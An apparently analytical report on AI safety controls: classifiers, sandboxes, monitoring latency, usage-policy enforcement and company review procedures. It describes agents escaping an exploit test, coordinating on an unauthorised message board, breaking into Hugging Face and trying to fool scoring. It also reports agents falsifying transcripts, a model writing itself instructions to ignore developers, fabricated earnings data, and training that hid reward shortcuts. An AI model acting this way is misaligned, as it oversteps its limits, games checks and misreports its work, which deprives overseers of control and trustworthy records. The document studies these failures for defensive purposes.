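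The policy's promise about classifiers covers chemical and biological weapons but not cyberattacks. Claude Fable 5 does have classifiers against cyberattacks, and Anthropic has published a list of the harms they are and are not meant to prevent, along with a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Both are useful to customers and testers.

The minimum standard is also rather low. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the first design had more weaknesses per query than any of its successors, and four attacks defeated it completely. Anthropic adds that it will keep "equally or more robust measures over time", which could mean each improvement raises the standard. But the only comparison in the policy is with the first classifiers, so the company could arguably return to them without breaking its commitment.

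It is also unclear what "as robust" means when attackers improve. It could mean that a new classifier performs as well against the attacks of 2026 as the original did against those of 2025, which would make it a better classifier, or only that it matches the original against today's attacks, in which case it might let many more through than the original did in 2025. Anthropic could settle this by keeping a working copy of the original, having the same testers attack both systems every few months, and publishing both results. Its policy already includes the goal of making its internal testers better at finding jailbreaks than the participants in its reward programmes, so it should soon have suitable testers.

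The most serious omission is coverage, because even a robust classifier gives no protection on traffic it doesn't check. The classifiers were off for tens of thousands of contractors until April, although the February policy was already in force. The promise would be considerably more useful if Anthropic also reported what share of its traffic the classifiers had checked, how many organisations held exemptions, and how many employees could switch the classifiers off.

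## Isolating models during training and testing

Refusal training and classifiers protect against people who want to misuse a model. During training and testing, a company also has to protect outsiders from the model itself, which may have had little safety training and may be running with its classifiers off. The usual safeguard is a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where a model can run code without reaching other systems. A sandbox is an engineering control and seems like a good one because it works without anyone deciding to use it, although OpenAI's models got out of theirs in July 2026.

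### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software weaknesses. The models worked as agents, planning and carrying out long series of actions by themselves. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents instead found a way to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of this.

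METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and looked for a general way to make the scoring program accept a false solution. METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. They believed the program would check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

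Some agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. Others refused to take part. Agents that run on the same model are probably even worse checks on each other than colleagues in the same workgroup.

METR's investigation provides good evidence about what the agents did, but it can't show whether the new safeguards work. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR reports no important redactions beyond those it marks. The investigation mainly covered 7 to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's planned fixes.

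### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
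| 5 July | Staff investigated an outage and found that agents had taken over an internal service | Staff repaired the service, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity | OpenAI stopped the tests, and linked them to the breach the next day |

Agents regained internet access on 8 July, a day after testing resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to trace the breach to its own models.

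The barrier failed first, and then people who had evidence of the failure let the work continue or restarted it too soon. This history gives no reason to rank procedures above barriers, but it does show that an alert helps little unless people make a good decision afterwards.

OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, which is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from the incident, so this was partly a test on known examples. The page would also have gone to the same kind of on-call staff who let the run continue in June.

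The same caution applies to an earlier test. In July, OpenAI replayed situations in which a model had misbehaved inside the company, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But a replay only tests whether a monitor can recognise an old problem, which is easier than recognising a new one.

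Monitors also need accurate records. METR found that agents falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors and graders see. The two findings may concern different records, but an agent that could alter the logs would disable both the monitor and any later investigation.

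### What OpenAI rebuilt

OpenAI announced its first changes on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It went further in October, as Campbell reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the full system in November. The measures belong to two tiers of the hierarchy.

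| Measure | Announced | Tier | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger isolation of workloads (individual training or testing jobs) | August | Engineering | Configure it correctly |
| Removal of vulnerable shared services | August | Engineering | Avoid adding similar ones later |
| No live internet access during frontier training | October | Engineering | Refuse exceptions |
| Automated monitoring | August | Administrative where staff must respond | Judge the alert |
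| Paging staff, who should pause anything they cannot clear within 30 minutes | August | Administrative | Answer, investigate and stop the job |
| Automatic stop when monitoring detects internet access | November | Engineering | Nothing at the time |
| Central system that halts a job's output within 35 seconds | November | Administrative when it waits for an order | Decide to stop the job |

Removing a shared service comes closest to elimination. The model keeps its hacking ability but cannot escape through that service.

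OpenAI's monitoring starts with simple detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. It did not say what share of its total computing those models use, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If they use half, monitoring would add about 10% to the total. Anthropic's most efficient classifier design probably adds less than 1%, so OpenAI has a much stronger financial motive to cut back on monitoring.

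Under the 30-minute rule, OpenAI's teams are "expected to pause the activity" if they cannot clear the alert in time. Press accounts made this sound more automatic than it is. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI immediately halts the process. If nobody answers the page, the job keeps running under OpenAI's rule, whereas the system eWeek describes would stop it.

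OpenAI could turn this administrative control into an engineering one by reversing the default, so that the job stops after 30 minutes unless somebody approves it. An unanswered page would then waste computing time instead of leaving a dangerous job running. OpenAI says it is working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. One step towards this is the automatic stop for internet access, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes in its account of the November document.

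### Thirty-five seconds and two hours

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central halt system connected to every research job that runs a model. It stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also does so if the system itself goes down. The halt happens in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on researchers remembering to build a stop function into their programs. This is good engineering, but the 35 seconds begin only once a person or an automatic rule has decided to stop the job.

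The total delay is

time to raise the alert + time to decide + time to halt.

Under the August targets, the monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and staff then have 30 minutes to clear it. With the new halt, the total is just under 61 minutes. The halt takes about 1% of that time, so making it instantaneous would hardly help, while halving the time staff have to clear the alert would save 15 minutes.

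In a smaller escape on 20 September, an agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI did not stop the job until two and a half hours had passed, more than two hours after the review began. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff took at least four times as long as it allows. OpenAI then suspended training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

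Such delays matter more the faster the agents work. Factory engineers face the same problem when deciding how far from a press to put its light curtain. If a hand moves at 1.6 metres a second and the press takes half a second to stop, the curtain has to be at least 0.8 metres away. If the hand moves faster, the curtain has to be farther away or the press has to stop sooner.

At Hugging Face, agents went from running code on one part of the system to administrator-level control of several parts in under 13 hours. A response within an hour would have stopped them well before they got that far. Agents ten times as fast would need about 78 minutes, which would leave a team that took the full hour less than 20 minutes to spare. A team that took as long as OpenAI's did in September would be too late.

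### An engineering control and its assumptions

OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the incident. According to the technical report, the controls reflected the company's "understanding of the threat at the time". In effect, OpenAI had wrongly assumed that its models would not find unknown flaws in the supporting software and that agents on separate tasks would not pool their work.

The first became even less safe within weeks. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model, given the right tools and access, could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction.

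The design of a steel cage around a machine also rests on assumptions, such as how hard a broken part could hit it. But the machine does not get stronger between inspections, while AI companies are trying to make each model more capable than the last. A sandbox should therefore rank as an engineering control only for models no more capable than those it has withstood in tests. For a stronger model, it should count as unproven until the company repeats the tests. Companies could make this easy to check by naming the most capable model they have tested each barrier against.

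OpenAI now continually uses its strongest models to attack its own containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what these agents found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. However, these tests can use only existing models, and the next training run may produce a better attacker.

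The sandbox also isolates a model for only part of its development. Before release, OpenAI's employees start using the model for ordinary work outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. This is much wider access than it had during training, when the strictest barriers contained it. At that stage OpenAI relies more on the model's own training, on classifiers and on monitoring.

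Other organisations have had similar failures. Anthropic and Meta said after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute tightened internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered how it designs them.

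Redesigning a test can remove a hazard at its source. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Withdrawing the unsolved tasks might have removed most of the motive for the attack without adding a barrier, much as the chemical plant could stop taking samples that nobody needed. But some of those tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, and a developer needs hard tasks to discover what a new model can do.

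One of OpenAI's results doesn't fit the hierarchy well. When OpenAI ran the tests with the standing instructions and surrounding software it uses for customers, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. Part of that measure is telling the model how to behave, and in a factory, instructions would rank near the bottom of the hierarchy. The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI devised them after the attack, but an effect that large deserves attention. Instructions still aren't a substitute for isolation, because cutting 700 attacking agents by a factor of 100 would leave seven, and a single agent was enough to start the message board.

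### The system-safety objection

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer associated with STPA, has long argued that accidents in complex systems can arise from interactions between parts even when every part works as designed. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system, including the managers and the information that reaches them. The objection to grading safeguards one at a time is based on this view.

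The Hugging Face incident supports much of this objection. OpenAI had set up the internal service central to the incident partly as a protection, so that agents could install software without contacting the public internet directly. An analyst using the hierarchy would have classed the service as an engineering control, yet the agents got out through it.

Several other decisions were reasonable on their own. OpenAI trained the model to be persistent and to cooperate, because both help with long tasks. It gave agents large amounts of computing power and switched off safeguards to measure their full ability. These choices, combined with impossible tasks and a service that all the agents could reach, produced an organised attack. The people responsible for the July response did not see the danger despite the observations made in May, a failure of communication that also fits Leveson's account.

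The case only partly illustrates her argument, because some components did fail. Agents exploited software flaws that nobody had known about. But OpenAI warns that agents can combine weaknesses into routes that assessing each weakness separately may not reveal.

Defenders of the hierarchy can reply that STPA helps analysts find dangerous interactions, while the hierarchy helps them choose a remedy. Once an analyst sees that agents can interact through a shared service, the company could tell staff to watch the service, monitor it automatically or remove it. The hierarchy ranks removal highest, and OpenAI eventually chose removal for its research environment.

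Removal also deals with interactions directly. If 1,200 agents can all reach one service, the number of pairs that could communicate through it is

1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400.

Without the service, and if no other channel exists, the number is zero. No monitor or staff rule could simplify the system that much.

This reply works only if the company looks for interactions before it ranks the remedies and again after every change. Control Room, for example, connects jobs that might otherwise have little in common. OpenAI has prepared for it to break down, but an intruder might instead take it over and keep a dangerous job running. This is plausible because in July agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The technical report recommends additional safeguards against attacks on the control systems.

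Outside investigators could test whether OpenAI's changes work together. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators of such incidents to assess whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes.

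## Usage policies and their enforcement

A company's usage policy sets out what people may not do with its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds everyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including businesses that build on its Claude models and those businesses' own customers, who may never have seen the policy. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

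A usage policy is an administrative control, like a warning sign on an electrical cabinet, because it does not itself block anything. It is weaker than the sign in one respect, because some users want to do exactly what the policy prohibits, while hardly anyone wants an electric shock. The policy has more force with customers such as banks and hospitals, which have lawyers to read it and could lose their contracts by violating it. It also gives the company grounds to close an account, so its value against malicious users depends almost entirely on enforcement.

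One of Anthropic's clauses covers customers who let Claude operate dangerous machinery without human approval of each action. The equipment, or a controller independent of the model, must enforce limits on things like speed and force, and the machine must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. The clause goes beyond a warning by requiring an engineering control, much as a factory regulator requires machine guards. If the customer complies, the limits protect bystanders even when the model gives a bad command.

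### What Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect eight days after Anthropic's current version. The two companies prohibit much the same things, but Anthropic goes into more detail.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No designing, producing or testing; names targeting software and making germs more lethal or transmissible | No development, procurement or use, "including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive) |
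| Cyberattacks | No finding or exploiting flaws without the system owner's authorisation | No breach of another's system, including "malicious or abusive cyber activity" |
| Countries | No access that breaks a separate policy on supported regions | No clause on countries |
| Exceptions | Verification programmes; tailored contracts with some governments | Case-by-case approval for specific partners |

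The extra detail on weapons mainly helps honest customers. A maker of drone software can see that Anthropic prohibits targeting, but has to decide for itself what counts as weapons development under OpenAI's wording.

Under Anthropic's rule on cyberattacks, a request to find flaws in a program is legitimate if the program's owner has authorised it and a violation otherwise. A conversation rarely includes proof of authorisation, and a classifier that sees only the request cannot tell legitimate requests from violations.

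OpenAI also prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic requires prior authorisation for jailbreaking. Honest researchers are the most likely to obey these rules, and the companies need their discoveries. Anthropic has partly addressed this problem by opening a programme for reporting possible cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model.

According to OpenAI's changelog, developers needed the company's approval before launching an application until October 2022. In November 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring them to register applications and relied on monitoring instead. Approval was the stronger control because it can stop a harmful product before anyone uses it, while monitoring can catch it only afterwards. The 2026 policy requires approval for some uses, including national security and law enforcement work, and for services that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models.

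### From a suspicious account to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company investigates misuse. Together with the usage policy, it gives this sequence:

1. Detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners or public sources point to an account.
2. Investigators review its activity to learn what the user was doing and how.
3. They identify who is behind it, if the evidence allows.
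4. Anthropic warns the user, or limits, suspends or closes the account.
5. In some cases it informs the authorities.
6. A banned user can appeal.

Few accounts can get this much attention. Anthropic (2026) counted 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of the year, or about 63,000 a day. If reviewers spent five minutes on each account and worked eight-hour days, the company would need more than 650 of them on duty every day. Software therefore probably decides most bans without a human step. People are still needed for complicated cases, such as state espionage or a weapons project, where a slow or mistaken decision could do the most harm.

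Neither company promises to act on every violation. Anthropic says it "may" warn a user or close an account, and OpenAI says rule-breakers "may" lose access. But both commit to reporting child sexual abuse material. For the cases in its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) shared intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate". This discretion is reasonable, since a careless student and a criminal gang call for different responses, but it also means a company could leave a dangerous account open without breaking any promise.

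Investigators also need records. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly to study jailbreaks, even though this puts it at a disadvantage with customers. Some organisations are exempt, and investigators cannot later search any conversations that the company did not keep.

A banned user can try again under a new account, although Anthropic prohibits that too. Suppose each account lasts *T* days before the company closes it, and opening another takes *r* days. The user then has access for this share of the time:

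*T* / (*T* + *r*).

If an account lasts ten days and replacing it takes an hour, the user has access 99.6% of the time. If replacing it takes 30 days, that falls to 25%. Closing accounts faster therefore does little to limit access while new ones are easy to open.

Someone with many accounts may lose no access when one is banned. Miller (2026) reported in *Anthropic Identifies Illicit Campaigns Targeting Its AI Models* that in February 2026 Anthropic identified more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to three AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of roughly 670 each, so losing any one of them would have reduced the operators' access very little.

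### What the misuse reports cannot show

Anthropic publishes enforcement totals every six months. Anthropic (2025) gave the first row of this table, and its next two reports gave the others.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |

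The number of bans Anthropic overturned was about 3% to 4% of the number users appealed. This is some evidence that it makes few mistakes, but the company reviews its own decisions, and a user who can open a new account in an hour has little reason to appeal.

The 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 were nearly eight times the total for the previous six months. Misuse may have grown, detection may have improved, or a few operators may have opened accounts in bulk. The stated grounds for bans also widened. Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of the usage policy, while Anthropic (2026) added violations of the terms of service and the rules on supported regions.

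The number of reports of child sexual abuse material depends partly on how companies detect it. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. For the first half, it described matching uploads against known material. By the second, it had added classifiers, which can also flag uncatalogued material, so much of the rise may come from better detection.

Case studies are better evidence of how people misuse models than of how often they do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) contains eight, including romance scams and covert influence campaigns. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) by the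 law firm Mishcon de Reya. But Anthropic chose accounts it had enough detail about, so the sample probably underrepresents careful attackers who left few traces.

In its September report, Anthropic found no malicious activity on its Fable or Mythos models. This is only mildly reassuring, because Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of the nine months covered, and some misuse may have gone undetected.

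A company could estimate how much it misses. Biologists count the fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Similarly, if one detection method finds *n*₁ abusive accounts, another finds *n*₂, and *m* accounts appear in both, the estimated total is

*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

If automated tools find 200 accounts, outside tips lead to 100, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 1,000 accounts. The company has found 280 and missed about 720. This assumes the two methods are independent. If both tend to find the same careless users, the true total is higher. A company could also pay testers to open accounts and behave like attackers, then publish the share it caught. Either figure would be better evidence about enforcement than the number of bans.

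### Identity checks and verified access

Identity checks make a banned account harder to replace. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* describes a policy, due to take effect in July 2026, that requires some Claude users to upload a photo of a government ID. An Anthropic engineer said it would apply to a small subset of users. The main objection is privacy. Persona, which runs the checks, had already drawn criticism after researchers found it comparing people's biometric data with government watchlists.

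An identity check becomes a barrier when software withholds something until the user passes the check. In Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), for example, approved security professionals get looser cyber safeguards, and everyone else keeps the default ones.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
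| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

Software enforces some of the conditions. On Anthropic's developer platform, an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses the special access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Other conditions depend on trust. Applicants for the two higher tiers must attest that they run background checks and control their own devices, and an attestation is an administrative control.

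Identity verification helps mainly because it makes bans harder to escape and gives investigators a name to start with. Checking a passport doesn't reveal what someone intends to do, and verification cannot stop an approved user from running a forbidden task for a friend.

### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing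 the order.

Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it did so because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Nationality is much harder to check than location. An internet address gives a rough location, which a user can disguise, but it does not show citizenship. Gizmodo points out that most American states' driving licences don't show citizenship either. The law firm Greenberg Traurig adds in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that requests also arrive through companies' internal tools and automated agents. Anthropic may then see only the customer's account, not the employee who typed the question. To keep the models available only to Americans, Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship from individual users and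 similar checks by its business customers.

The order was a rule about people, and Anthropic could guarantee compliance only by shutting off access entirely. This worked, but it also cut off every American user.

Restricting foreigners was also poorly suited to the danger. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Such a method would help an American criminal as much as a foreign one. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit, and that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a less sympathetic security researcher, Peter Girnus, who argued that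 if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but causes more false alarms. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Anthropic's account of the changes includes the new classifier and more government testing, but no nationality check.

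Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, yet the government approved its return to a set of American organisations on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls. A company can check a short list of known customers in advance, but not the general public. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

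### When the weights are public

Account bans, identity checks and off switches all depend on the company running the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, its usage policy applies only as a condition of the licence. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, includes an acceptable use policy. Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks the policy, and that person must then delete the model. But Meta has no account to close and no record of what people do with their copies, so it is unlikely to learn of a violation or know whether the person deleted the model. Some developers use general software licences such as the MIT licence, which does not restrict how people use the model.

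Licence terms still influence businesses that could be sued. A cloud company that hosts an open model can set its own usage policy and ban customers, though banned customers can move to another host or run the model privately. An order like the one in June could stop a developer from offering further downloads, but it could not disable the copies people already have.

A model's abilities can also spread beyond its usage policy without anyone publishing or stealing its weights. OpenAI prohibits customers from training substitutes on its models' outputs, partly because this can transfer capabilities without the safeguards. If a customer does so and publishes the new model, OpenAI cannot ban the people who use it. Similarly, Anthropic could prevent further copying by closing the 24,000 fraudulent accounts, but it could not recover the answers their operators had already collected.

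## Staff procedures inside AI companies

A company has more control over its staff than over its customers. It can train staff, read their logs and dismiss them, so its rules for them should work better than a usage policy. These rules are still administrative controls, and people don't always follow them or apply them well. In June 2026, on-call staff at OpenAI let a test continue after an alert. At Anthropic, nobody noticed for almost a year that a setting had switched off the biological classifiers for contractors.

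### Anthropic's responsible officer

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, puts one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources, and decides how to interpret the policy where it is unclear.

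Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models, which goes through four steps:

1. The company's experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other employees look for gaps and weak methods. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders as well.
3. The chief executive and the officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.
4. They send the report, the internal comments and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors.

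Anthropic's board and its trust normally learn of the decision after the executives have made it. But they must approve the report if the company's case relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose. This exception is well chosen, because a company racing its competitors will find that argument easy to believe.

Employees who think Anthropic is breaking its policy can report it, anonymously if they wish. Their choice of recipients includes an executive who does not report to the officer and, for complaints about the officer, a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the employee from retaliation, and to update the board every quarter on all reports, even those it finds unsupported. Otherwise managers could keep a complaint from the board by rejecting it. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement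 agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

The weak point is that the same officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and receives complaints about breaches. The board must approve changes to the policy but not new interpretations, so an officer under pressure could avoid a breach by reading a rule more loosely. The policy also doesn't specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

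### OpenAI's reviews before each stage

In November 2026, OpenAI divided a model's life into three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and public release. Before moving to the next stage, a model has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 describes what happens at each move.

| Move | What OpenAI checks | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| From research to staff use | Alignment (whether the model behaves as intended), how easily monitors can follow it, and its behaviour in replays of recorded coding work | Classifiers against cyber and biological misuse, set up as they are for the public; automatic review of risky coding actions |
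| From staff use to public release | Further alignment and safety tests, resistance to automated attacks, and alerts from the period of staff use; outside tests for the most capable models | A published report on the test results; investigation of suspicious accounts |

Staff use serves as a trial before release, although a model in that trial can already access the company's source code. Someone has to interpret the results of most of the checks, and the review is weak if that person has little power to refuse approval.

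OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) gives reviewers rather little of that power. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, then advises the leadership whether the model is safe enough to release. The executives responsible for the business then decide whether the model has passed this required review.

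OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework adds a more promising requirement. When the company accepts a remaining risk, it must write down why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. If OpenAI had written in the spring of 2026 that its sandbox was adequate only while agents could not communicate, the message board that one of its teams noticed in late May would have been an obvious reason to stop.

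OpenAI also has an incident response plan. Staff grade the severity of an incident, notify the right teams, find its cause and extent, and work out whether the law requires a report. They then hold a retrospective "if needed". Making the retrospective optional is risky for small incidents such as the May sighting, whose importance may become clear only when somebody compares them with each other.

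### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It splits that claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to test.

For a training run, the broad claim might be that the model will not harm anyone outside the company. Three smaller claims could support it: the model cannot reach the internet, staff would notice if it did, and they could stop it within an hour. The evidence for the last claim might be a timed drill. If the drill takes two hours, any reader can see that the argument fails at that claim.

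OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of model misbehaviour. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration. It expects that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings its own complex behaviour.

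A finished safety case can also be worthless. Britain's Royal Air Force had one for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. They had left about 40% of the hazards they identified unresolved. An AI company risks the same mistake if it writes its safety case after choosing a launch date, because everyone already knows which conclusion is expected.

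### Google's training accident

Google does not penalise what its models write in their chain of thought, because a model punished for admitting something may stop admitting it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google meant to penalise shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) but accidentally penalised the model's written reasoning too.

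Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone watching only the first figure would have thought that training was going well.

The accident also weakened a second safeguard. Monitors that read a model's reasoning work best when the model writes down what it is doing, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. One wrong setting in training could make such a monitor much less useful, even if nobody changed the monitor.

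Reminding staff of the rule would do little to prevent a repeat, since the penalty reached the reasoning by accident. An engineering control would do more, such as a program that removes the reasoning before calculating any penalty and stops the run if any gets through. Google's figures come from one run, so they show how much damage this mistake can do, but not how often developers make it.

### Lapses at other companies

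*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes misbehaviour that OpenAI made public in September. In one case, an unreleased model wrote instructions into its own working summaries, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model searched public code for leaked access keys, then made up earnings data when it could not get the real figures. OpenAI's Kai Chen attributed the incidents partly to models improving faster than expected and partly to things the company could have done better. OpenAI acknowledged that its security controls had been insufficient.

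The earliest incident dated from October 2025, about eleven months before the public heard of it. OpenAI has since set deadlines for publishing incidents. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff then decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI will publish within six business days if the case is ready, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, will take longer.

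According to 日本時事新聞, an OpenAI employee who is overruled can appeal to senior leadership, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about publication. Both decisions are made inside the company. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI meets its deadlines only if it also publishes the date from which each case's deadline is counted.

Anthropic and Google have had more ordinary lapses. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished one round of capability tests three days late. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter cycle had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published the model card, which describes the model's tests and limits. Outsiders noticed Google's delay because both dates were public, but they know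 about Anthropic's only because the company reported it.

### The resignation of David Robinson

The most serious criticism of OpenAI's reviews comes from David Robinson, who helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic*. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks necessary.

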